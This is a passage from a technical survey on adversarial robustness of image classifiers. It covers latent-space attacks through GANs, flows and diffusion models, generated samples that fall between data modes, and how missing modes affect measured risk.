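where the loss is low when the classifier is wrong. The standard attack on pixels, PGD, enforces its distance limit by projection. Whenever a gradient step makes the perturbation longer than $\epsilon$, the attack scales it back to length $\epsilon$, which is trivial to compute. Here the search changes $z$, but the limit applies to the image. The latent vectors whose images lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a region with no known formula, so a projection would mean solving another hard optimisation problem after every step.

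Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the limit and minimise a weighted sum:

$$\min_z\ \|g_y(z) - x\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(f(g_y(z)),\, y\big).$$

A search succeeds if the classifier misclassifies the final image and that image lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The measured in-distribution robustness is the share of test images for which no search succeeds.

The circle from the first section shows how such a search can fail. The starting input is $x = (1, 0)$, and the classifier separates right from left. The loss is the horizontal coordinate while that is positive, and zero once the prediction changes. Near $x$, moving along the circle increases the distance term but barely reduces the loss, so any search that starts within $1/\lambda$ of $x$ returns to $x$. With $\lambda = 2$, a search that starts 10 degrees around the circle returns to $x$, while one that starts at 40 degrees reaches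 the boundary at the top of the circle, 1.41 away from $x$. With $\lambda$ below 0.71, every search that starts in the right half returns to $x$.

A large $\lambda$ can push the search to a misclassified image far from $x$ when a closer one exists, and that image then fails the distance check. Zhang and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ could differ greatly between images. They start at $\lambda = 1$ and run five rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, lowering $\lambda$ after a success and raising it after a failure.

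Finding a starting point for the search was also a problem. For generated digits, they first ran a separate optimisation to find a latent vector whose image was as close as possible to $x$. On ImageNet10, their set of BigGAN images, this often failed to get within $\epsilon$ of $x$ when $\epsilon$ was small, even though an exact solution existed because BigGAN had generated every test image. They solved this by recording the latent vector that generated each test image and starting from there, which isn't possible for real photographs because they have no recorded latent vector.

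### Why the result is not a strict lower bound

Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers after every fifth epoch of robust training. In every setting, in-distribution robustness was well above unconstrained robustness and closer to the theoretical cap, especially on ImageNet10. Fawzi and colleagues had earlier measured distances and also found the in-distribution ones to be larger.

Some of the difference may come from the search methods. PGD changes pixels directly and starts next to the image, whereas the latent search can change the image only through the generator. The failed reconstructions on ImageNet10 show that an optimiser can miss a solution that exists. It could also miss a misclassified image, and each miss makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

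The measured value could therefore exceed the intrinsic robustness it is supposed to bound from below, while the computed cap is too low. Both errors bring the two curves closer together, so their closeness on ImageNet10 is weak evidence that the cap is tight. A strict lower bound would require a proof that no misclassified input exists within $\epsilon$.

### Limiting the latent step instead

Most other studies limit the change in the latent vector:

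$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathrm{Loss}\big(f(g(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\| \le \eta,$$

where the loss is now the usual training loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. Projection is easy again, because it only has to shorten $\zeta$ or clip its entries. But the search no longer measures in-distribution risk at a fixed $\epsilon$, because the same latent step can move one image much further than another.

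The four main studies of this type differ mostly in how they find a latent vector for a real image. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* uses the encoder of a VAE-GAN, with a separate model and ten latent dimensions for each class. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) invert a flow, which gives the latent vector exactly. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) instead change the dataset so that every image lies exactly in the generator's range. They train a StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic images, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, then build OM-ImageNet by replacing each of 76,680 photographs with the closest StyleGAN output they can find. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues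 (2022) use class-conditional generators with an inverse mapping.

| Study | Generator | Main data | Largest latent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* | VAE-GANs | Letters, clothing, faces | 0.3 per entry |
| Lin and colleagues | StyleGAN | OM-ImageNet | 0.02 per entry |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ length 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Conditional GAN or VAE | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 1 and 0.1 |

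The last column has no common unit, so the attack success rates in these studies can't be compared with each other or with standard benchmarks. Yüksel and colleagues provide a partial conversion. Their latent attack moved CIFAR-10 images by an average of 4.61 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.44 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, compared with 1.13 and 0.03 for a standard PGD attack. A classifier that fails under the latent attack has therefore failed at about four times the $\ell_2$ distance of the PGD attack. A flow can generate every image, so only the limit on the latent step restricts this search.

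The same measurements show how unevenly a flow stretches its latent space. Yüksel and colleagues also added random noise to the latent vectors, clipping each entry at 0.25. Over 3,072 entries, such a step has a length of about 10, and it moved images by 4.18. The adversarial steps had a length of at most 1 but moved images slightly further, so they moved images about eleven times as far per unit of latent length. A Lipschitz estimate from random steps, like the one Zhang and colleagues made for GANs, would miss most of this stretching.

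### Training on the inputs that a search finds

On-manifold adversarial training searches the latent space during training and trains the classifier to assign the original label to each image the search finds. The table shows accuracy after different kinds of training. For the pixel attack, Lin and colleagues used a perturbation size of 4/255 on OM-ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

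| Data | Training | Unperturbed | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OM-ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| OM-ImageNet | Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| OM-ImageNet | Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| OM-ImageNet | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
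| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

The results for robustness agree. Training on one kind of attack protects mainly against that kind, and training on both gives most of the benefit of each. Training on both also helped against some attacks not used in training. On OM-ImageNet, accuracy under an attack that adds artificial fog was 19.8% after training on pixel attacks alone and 31.8% after training on both. Xiao and colleagues also give ImageNet results, but these match Lin and colleagues' figures almost exactly and are not an independent replication.

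Results conflict on whether training on latent attacks improves accuracy on unperturbed images. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points on OM-ImageNet and lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* reports clear gains on synthetic letters and smaller ones on handwritten characters, but the benefit diminished on clothing and faces, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. When Yüksel and colleagues applied the VAE-GAN method to CIFAR-10, it reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training with rotations and flips and 96.6% for their own flow method. With only 5% of the training images, the figures were 58.9%, 64.1% and 80.4%, respectively.

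Yüksel and colleagues attribute the difference to exact encoding. With a VAE-GAN, the classifier is trained on distorted copies of the images even when the latent step is zero, while a flow returns the originals. The other results fit this explanation, since OM-ImageNet also has no encoding error and accuracy rose there. But the studies also differ in their generators, step sizes and classifiers, and Yüksel and colleagues leave separating the effects of exact encoding and better modelling to future work.

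Higher accuracy after training on perturbed images does not prove that those images follow the data distribution. Yüksel and colleagues trained a classifier on 5% of SVHN, the house-number dataset, using latent attacks from two flows. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.9% with a flow trained on SVHN, and to 90.5% with one trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no house numbers. Most of the gain can also come without searching for errors. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, random latent noise gave 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points less than the adversarial search.

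Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the original photographs. The network with ordinary training scored 67.2%, and the one trained on latent attacks scored 73.9%. A third network, trained with a simpler on-manifold method that takes one gradient step per search, scored 79.2%. But all these networks were trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs, so the comparison does not show whether on-manifold training would beat ordinary training on the photographs themselves.

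### Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

The case that adversarial examples leave the data manifold rests on a dataset built to have a known manifold. For *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, the researchers drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one using six continuous parameters. They attacked a classifier in pixel space and searched for the closest valid letter to each adversarial image. This was almost always the original letter, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the perturbation's full length was distance from it. A rougher test on handwritten characters, which approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

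A right angle is not very surprising, because a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The images have 784 pixels and the manifold has six dimensions, so a random direction's component along the manifold would be only about 9% of its length, and its perpendicular component would be 99.6%. The experiment therefore shows that pixel attacks are not strongly biased toward directions along the manifold, but it doesn't show that they are biased away from them.

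The researchers also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, the latent search succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that a search finds, and that pixel attacks exploit a separate weakness.

Xiao and colleagues dispute the view that adversarial examples are mainly an off-manifold problem. They report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. On CIFAR-10, their latent attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for the pixel attack. On MNIST, the pixel attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.9%, compared with 10.7% for the latent attack. Neither comparison is strong evidence about which kind of attack is more effective, because the two attacks have limits in different units, and a larger latent step would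 make the latent attack stronger. They also acknowledge that their latent attacks can move images far from the originals.

They therefore ran a second test with the same $\ell_2$ limit for both kinds of direction. For each CIFAR-10 class, they computed the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most and least. An attack confined to the 500 most variable directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, while one confined to the 500 least variable reduced it to 22%. Networks are evidently more sensitive to changes in the directions along which real images vary most. But Salvatore and colleagues put the dimension of a CIFAR-10 class at only 10 to 20, so a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images off the manifold. An attack that could use any direction reduced accuracy to 5%, so confining it to the most variable directions also weakened it.

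Xiao and colleagues report a similar pattern for an adversarially trained network, with accuracies of 58.7% and 66.4% when the attack could use 1,000 directions. These figures are hard to interpret because both are below the same network's 73.2% accuracy under an unrestricted attack, and restricting an attack cannot make it stronger at the same perturbation size.

Pixel attacks leave the manifold on the datasets where researchers have measured this, and searches confined to a generator's range also find errors. These findings are compatible, which resolves much of the disagreement. The training results suggest that the two methods find largely different errors. If most pixel attacks exploited errors on the manifold, on-manifold training should have weakened them, but it left accuracy under pixel attacks at 0.3% on OM-ImageNet and 3.2% on CIFAR-10.

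### The dimension of what a classifier accepts

Salvatore and colleagues (2026) approach the dispute from the classifier's side. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which it assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

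$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j s_j\big)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal axes of the samples. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and 3,072 if it is equal along all the axes of CIFAR-10's pixel space.

For a standard network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. A second method, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and the ratio was about the same for a description of a bedroom as for a string of random letters.

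The researchers propose that this explains adversarial examples, because if the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every image is close to it. In a simplified model where the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point is about $(3072 - d)/6$ plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. They tested the idea on 18 networks. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, and random noise was further from their perceptual manifolds. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for the three classes with the lowest ratios, 80 to 140, were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer.

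These measurements support the view that networks accept a vast number of inputs far from any photograph, but they are limited in what else they show. In the strict sense, the perceptual manifold of any continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to an accepted image leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where they start. Uniform noise has a ratio of 3,072. If a network accepts noise after a very small change, its samples are still almost uniform noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072. The ratio therefore partly measures the same thing as the distance from noise.

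The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network accepts with photographs that someone took, rather than with everything a person would accept. People still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they would call a cat also extends in every direction. The correlation across 18 networks does not show which property causes the other, and samples that start from noise cannot be used to measure how often a network errs on realistic images.

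### Do the found inputs keep their label?

A misclassified output counts as an error only if its true label is still the original one. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* builds this into its definition. An on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde x$ for an image of class $y$ must satisfy

$$f(\tilde x) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other class } y',$$

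where $p$ is the true distribution. Nobody knows $p$, so the researchers rely on the class-specific generators and keep every latent entry between −2 and 2. Some of the images they found are convincing, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Others are not. The search produced a malformed "A", and most of the faces it found were not very realistic. Lin and colleagues have no class-specific generators and depend entirely on the latent step being small.

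Measured robustness is too high when the search misses errors and too low when it counts images whose true class has changed. Suppose a search succeeds for 30 of 100 test images, giving a measured robustness of 70%. If 10 of the images it found belong to a different class from their starting images, and no valid errors lie near those 10 starting images, the correct figure is 80%. If the search also missed valid errors near 15 of the remaining 70 test images, the correct figure is 65%. Without a check on the labels, the measured value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness.

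Results for pixel attacks suggest that people should check the labels. In the human check described earlier, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 28% of the successful adversarial images no longer showed their original class. Latent searches often move images much further than those pixel attacks did, so their share could be higher. Automatic measures of realism are a poor substitute for human checks. Yüksel and colleagues found that their latent attacks stayed much closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than pixel attacks did by a common measure, the Fréchet inception distance (3.65 compared with 23.6). But this measure compares whole collections of images, so a collection could score well even if some images labelled as cats showed dogs.

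Recent methods use diffusion models, which can generate misclassified images without starting from a test image. They add the classifier's gradient to each denoising step, pushing the image towards an error. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) argues that two earlier methods, AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, often fail to keep the intended class. For example, one image that AdvDiffuser generated as a cat looks more like a tiger. The paper's method, RiskyDiff, adds a CLIP score for how well the image matches the class name. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified 71.5% of RiskyDiff's images, 65.1% of AdvDiffuser's and 12.5% of AdvDiff's.

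Their evidence that RiskyDiff keeps labels better is indirect. They added each method's images to the training data, reasoning that wrong labels would reduce accuracy. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings, a DenseNet classifier's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.9% with AdvDiff's images and rose to 85.9% with RiskyDiff's. The CIFAR-100 test was less decisive, with a ResNet-50 scoring 79.7% with RiskyDiff's images and 79.4% with ordinary diffusion images not designed to cause errors. Relying on CLIP is also risky, since Salvatore and colleagues found that it gives very high matching scores to images that look like noise. The diffusion model makes such images less likely, but a high score still doesn't show that a person would agree with the label.

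Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, describe a different problem with guided diffusion. Guidance from an ordinary classifier's gradient can produce an image that differs only by a small perturbation from the one the model would have produced without guidance. The intended label is then still correct, but the search has found another pixel-perturbation attack instead of a realistic mistake. To avoid this, they average the gradient over several transformed copies of the image and use a prompt that names both the true class and a second class to steer generation towards the overlap between them.

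Nine classifiers had an average error rate of 68.2% on images the method generated to fool a ResNet-50 into predicting a class similar to the intended one, compared with 5.7% on a set of unaltered photographs. But steering an image towards two classes makes its true label less certain. If a picture made from the prompt "banana and burger" shows both, "banana" is a reasonable answer, yet the study would count it as an error if the intended class was "burger".

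Poor image quality can also inflate the count. The highest average error rate in the study, 73.2%, was for images made to fool a large vision transformer with randomly chosen target classes. These images had the worst quality scores, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success rate.

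## Generated samples that fall between modes

A generator can also produce, without any search or guidance, images that mix two classes. If the real classes are separated, a continuous generator with a connected latent space must produce some of these images. A steeper generator produces fewer of these off-manifold samples, but it also weakens the limits on robustness that researchers derive from smoothness.

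### Why a continuous generator fills the gap

A continuous generator maps the straight line between any two latent vectors to an unbroken path of images. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the example of a path from a bird to a cat. If no real image lies between birds and cats, the path must pass through images that are neither.

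How often this happens depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose each input is a single number, and the real data form two equally common clusters, one ending at −1 and the other starting at +1. The latent variable is a standard Gaussian number, and the generator crosses the gap as $g(z) = Lz$. Every $z$ between $-1/L$ and $1/L$ then lands in the gap, which happens with probability

$$\Pr\big[|z| < 1/L\big] = 2\,\Phi(1/L) - 1.$$

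With $L = 10$, about 8% of samples fall in the gap, and with $L = 100$, about 0.8% do.

By the isoperimetric inequality, no generator with the same $L$ can do better if it gives both clusters equal probability. The inequality also covers more clusters. If $M$ clusters are at least a distance $D$ apart, the latent regions that produce them are at least $D/L$ apart, so the regions remain disjoint when each grows by $D/2L$. With equal probability for every cluster, the share of samples between clusters is at least

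$$1 - M\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac1M\big) - \tfrac{D}{2L}\Big).$$

The table gives this minimum for $D = 2$.

| Clusters | $L = 10$ | $L = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 24% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 3.3% |

Increasing $L$ from 10 to 100 removes about 90% of the samples that fall between modes, but it also multiplies the distance in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem by ten.

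All this assumes that the real classes are separated. Salmona and colleagues say that whether natural images form separated modes is an open problem, and suggest that the success of unconditional GANs on face photographs may be a sign that images of faces do not.

### Flows

The standard result for flows comes from *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019). The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region to which it gives probability. A flow and its inverse are both continuous, so the support of its outputs must have the same topology as the support of its latent distribution, including the number of separate pieces and holes. The support of a Gaussian is one piece with no holes, so a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution must also have outputs whose support is one piece with no holes.

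A flow could still come close to data with a different topology. Cornish and colleagues therefore consider the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest $B$ for which

$$\tfrac1B\,\|z-z'\| \le \|g(z)-g(z')\| \le B\,\|z-z'\| \quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

If the two supports differ in topology, a sequence of generators can approach the data distribution only if $B$ grows without limit. This theorem also covers GANs. A corollary extends it to data distributions that have some probability everywhere but are concentrated in separate regions, which is more realistic for images.

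Residual flows, which restrict the steepness of every layer, show the effect most clearly. In two-dimensional examples, a ten-layer residual flow placed a visible amount of probability outside the data's support, and a 100-layer one placed less there. Cornish and colleagues propose adding a random index to each layer so that the model can reroute latent vectors that would otherwise map to a gap between modes. On CIFAR-10, this improved a residual flow from 3.474 to 3.334 bits per dimension, while a larger flow without the index reached 3.422. These scores are only indirect evidence of fewer off-manifold samples, since they measure the density the model assigns to real images.

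The random index means giving up the exact density. An ordinary flow can be made steeper instead, but a flow with a very large $B$ can become impossible to invert accurately on a computer. Attacks such as that of Yüksel and colleagues depend on accurate inversion because they start from the exact latent vector of a real photograph.

### GANs

Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a GAN on 20,000 faces and 20,000 bedrooms, and some of its samples combined a face with a bedroom. They point out that a GAN can produce fewer of these blends by dropping part of the data. For example, a GAN that never produces bedrooms won't blend them with faces. A low rate of off-manifold samples may therefore come from poor coverage of the data.

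Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on one-dimensional data with two clusters whose centres were 20 standard deviations apart. The VAE produced both clusters but put many samples between them, while the GAN put few samples between them but missed parts of the data. In both models, the share of samples in the middle was about as low as the isoperimetric bound allowed for the network's Lipschitz constant. Many GANs use spectral normalisation, which limits the steepness of each layer, to make training more stable. When Salmona and colleagues applied it to the generator, the GAN concentrated on one cluster.

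Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, state the limit in terms of precision, the share of generated samples that lie in the support of the real data. Recall is the reverse, the share of real data in the support of the generated distribution, so it is a measure of coverage. For two equally common modes a distance $D$ apart, a generator that samples both equally has a precision $\bar\alpha$ satisfying

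$$\bar\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,e^{-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\alpha/2)^2/2} \le 1.$$

With $D = 2$ and $L = 10$, this gives a maximum of 92.1%, nearly the same as the 92.0% in the example above. They also prove that precision tends to zero as the number of modes grows, if $L$, $D$ and recall stay fixed. Their formula for many modes is looser than the one behind the table. With 1,000 modes and full recall, it gives a maximum precision of 81%, compared with 71% in the table. In their experiments on clusters in the plane, precision fell close to zero with 25 widely separated clusters.

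### Diffusion models

Diffusion models do better on separated clusters. Salmona and colleagues found that a diffusion model reproduced both clusters in their test, even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. Generation applies the network many times, so the whole process can have a much larger Lipschitz constant than the network. But a deterministic sampler is still a flow, and *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) notes that flows leave thin bridges of probability between modes.

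Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, showed these bridges by drawing 100 million samples from a model trained on three narrow clusters. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. This happened because the score, the gradient of the log density, changes abruptly between clusters, and the network learned a smoother version. When the true score was used instead, no samples fell in the gaps. Moving one cluster further away reduced the number of samples in that gap, whereas a generator with a fixed $L$ would put more samples in a wider gap.

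The same problem appeared in images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its samples contained two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, confirmed in one dimension that smoothing the score more puts more samples in the gaps between modes. They added a penalty for smoothness to the training objective, which reduced implausible samples by up to about a quarter.

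### What interpolation shows

Researchers often illustrate a generator by showing the images it produces along a path between two latent vectors. The simplest path is a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$. In 100 dimensions, two latent vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian are nearly perpendicular and about 10 long, so their midpoint is only about 7.1 long. Fewer than one draw in 100,000 is that short, so a poor image at the midpoint may be weak evidence about the samples the generator normally produces.

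Spherical interpolation avoids the short vectors by following an arc:

$$z_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z_0$ and $z_1$. Every vector on the arc has a typical length, but the arc is still a continuous path. If it starts at a bird and ends at a cat, it has to cross any gap between them.

A smooth sequence of images can therefore include implausible ones. A small $L$ guarantees a smooth sequence, but if the classes are separated, it also puts more samples in the gap between them. A sudden jump can be a better sign, because it suggests the generator crosses the gap quickly. In the one-dimensional example with $L = 100$, the gap takes up 1% of the route from $z = -1$ to $z = 1$, so ten evenly spaced samples would miss it.

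### Blends that score higher than photographs

The smoothest sequence of all is a slow dissolve from one photograph to another, in which every intermediate image is a double exposure. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, used such blends to test a version of Glow with a separate Gaussian in latent space for each class. They took pairs of real images from different classes and computed the likelihood of

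$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0$$

for 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An image passed as real if its likelihood was above a fixed threshold.

On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and all 100 blends passed the threshold for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real images. All blends of the 1,179 pairs passed, although the threshold rejected 21.4% of real test photographs.

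MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in how much the class determines about the image. A digit's class fixes most of its pixels, but photographs of cats vary in pose, lighting and background. Fetaya and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference in the model's likelihoods for blends by placing MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blends now followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. Contrast probably contributes too, because an equal blend of two unrelated images has half the pixel variance of either, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows give low-contrast images a higher density.

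Because the flow assigns blends a high density, a density threshold fails to stop an adversary from using them, even if the flow rarely generates them. Glow likewise assigns high density to house numbers that it does not generate. Fetaya and colleagues adapted the boundary attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong prediction. Their version also had to stay above the density threshold. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on no MNIST image, because the route between MNIST classes passes through images below the threshold.

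### The effect on measured risk

Blends have no clear label, so counting them as errors can inflate in-distribution risk. In the one-dimensional example with $L = 10$, suppose the true label is that of the nearer cluster and a classifier puts its boundary at 0.2 instead of 0. It labels every real input correctly, and no real input is within 0.8 of the boundary. But 0.8% of generated samples fall between 0 and 0.2 and count as errors. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the classifier's in-distribution adversarial risk is 4.8%, all of it from samples in the gap, while its adversarial risk on real inputs is zero.

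At larger distances, blends also affect the results for realistic samples. If a sample is at −1, the edge of the left cluster, and the classifier's boundary is at 0, the in-distribution robustness is 1, because the generator can produce inputs right up to the boundary. The nearest real input with a different prediction is at +1, a distance of 2, so the blends halve the measured robustness.

Latent searches are likely to find blends more often than random sampling does. A search tries to increase the classifier's loss, which usually moves the image towards a decision boundary, and the boundary between separated classes runs through the gap between them. The generator's output also changes fastest in the gap, so a short latent step can change the image a lot. This may explain some of the unrealistic letters and faces that the searches in the previous section found, though a malformed letter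 isn't necessarily a mixture of two letters.

### Remedies and what they remove

Removing samples that fall between modes can make the measured risk too low. Some real inputs are also ambiguous, such as handwritten 4s that look like 9s, and classifiers are most likely to get these wrong. A filter that discards everything near a decision boundary would make almost any classifier look robust. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also points out that not every interpolation between modes is a hallucination, and that users sometimes want new combinations of attributes.

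Conditioning a generator on class removes the gaps between classes but leaves those within a class. Tanielian and colleagues found unrealistic samples concentrated in the steepest parts of BigGAN's latent space even within single ImageNet classes, including "bubble", whose pictures come from very different settings. Conditioning does not necessarily remove any real inputs, but it gives every image exactly one label. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, the classifier is counted as wrong when it names the animal that the label leaves out.

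**Latent truncation** draws latent vectors only from the central part of the Gaussian. It mainly removes unusual images, such as rare poses and viewpoints, and can increase the share of blends. In the one-dimensional example with $L = 10$, the gap is at the centre of the latent space, so keeping only $|z| < 0.5$ raises the share of samples in the gap from 8% to 21%. This is consistent with the results for BigGAN, where truncation worked well for parachutes, a fairly uniform class, but filtering by steepness could do better for bubbles and house finches.

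**Filtering by Jacobian norm** discards samples from regions where the generator's output changes fastest with its input $z$. The Jacobian is the matrix of the generator's partial derivatives, and Tanielian and colleagues estimate its norm by adding small random noise to $z$ and measuring how far the output moves. The table shows their results for a Wasserstein GAN, which trains its discriminator to estimate a distance between distributions, and for two alternatives discussed below.

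| Method | MNIST precision | MNIST recall | Clothing precision | Clothing recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Least steep 90% kept | 92.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Least steep 80% kept | 93.3% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
| Mixture latents | 89.0% | 93.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Several generators | 93.4% | 92.3% | 87.4% | 88.1% |

The filter removes many realistic images along with the blends. By these figures, about 9 of every 100 unfiltered digits are off-manifold. Discarding the steepest 20 removes only three or four of those 9, so the other 16 or 17 discarded digits were realistic. They come from places where the image changes quickly, which could include genuine styles between two common ones. Filtering also lowers the largest slope among the remaining samples, but their latent vectors no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, so one cannot simply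 use the lower $L$ in the theorems of Fawzi and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues.

A similar filter is possible for diffusion models. Aithal and colleagues track the model's prediction of the final image during generation and discard samples whose prediction is still changing at a late stage. For the simple shapes, this removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the others. For hands, it removed 80% of those with the wrong number of fingers, but also 19% of the normal ones.

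Filtering by discriminator keeps samples that the discriminator scores as likely to be real. If the discriminator were perfect, $D(x)/(1-D(x))$ would equal the ratio of the real density to the generated density, and accepting samples in proportion to that ratio would correct the distribution wherever the generator can produce samples. A trained discriminator only approximates this ratio and may reject genuine images of a kind that was rare in its training data. Tanielian and colleagues note that the method also needs a discriminator trained to classify images as real or generated, which rules out the usual Wasserstein GAN.

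**Mixture latents** replace the single Gaussian with several, ideally one for each mode. The latent space is still connected, but very little probability remains between the components. With two components centred at −5 and +5, the generator with $L = 10$ would put about three in ten million samples in the gap. Nobody knows the right number of components, though. In the table, the method lowered precision on MNIST but raised it for clothing.

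Using several separate generators raises the same question of how many to use. When Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained five equally likely generators on faces and bedrooms, the extra ones produced images that were neither. Learning how often to use each generator largely solved this and cut the error in the proportions of faces and bedrooms to less than half that of a single GAN. But the model may miss a small group of real images that has no component or generator of its own, or real images that lie between two larger groups.

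## Real inputs that the generator misses

A generator whose images all look realistic may still never produce some kinds of image found in the real data, a fault called mode dropping. A related fault is memorisation, where the generator reproduces particular training images instead of creating new ones from the same distribution. In both cases, measuring adversarial risk on generated images leaves out part of the real distribution. It is hard to estimate how much, and generators with excellent image-quality scores can still miss real photographs, especially rare ones.

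### What a missing 5% allows

Suppose the proxy distribution $\mu$ matches the real distribution $P$ on 95% of its probability and gives no weight to the other 5%. If $\rho$ is the distribution of the missing inputs, then $P = 0.95\,\mu + 0.05\,\rho$. Adversarial risk is a probability, so it averages in the same proportions. With a measured risk $r$ on the proxy and an unknown risk $s$ on the missing inputs,

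$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}^\epsilon_P(f) = 0.95\,r + 0.05\,s, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The real risk can therefore be anywhere from $0.95r$ to $0.95r + 0.05$. If the measured risk is 30%, the real risk is between 28.5% and 33.5%, which is fairly close. But if the measured risk is 1%, the real risk is between 0.95% and 5.95%, so it could be almost six times as high as measured. Drawing more generated images makes the estimate of $r$ more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

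The uncertainty is larger for in-distribution risk because an adversary could also move to the missing inputs. The lower limit of $0.95r$ still holds, but the upper limit doesn't. If the classifier misclassifies every missing input, and every covered image has a missing input within $\epsilon$, the real in-distribution risk is 100% even when $r$ is zero.

### Estimating recall

An exact value for recall would give the size of the missing share, but nobody knows the support of either distribution. Researchers therefore estimate recall from distances between samples, usually after a pretrained network has converted the images to features. A 2019 estimate draws a ball around each generated image, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. A real image counts as covered if it falls inside any of these balls. A later metric, called coverage, draws the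 balls around real images instead and measures the share of balls that contain a generated image.

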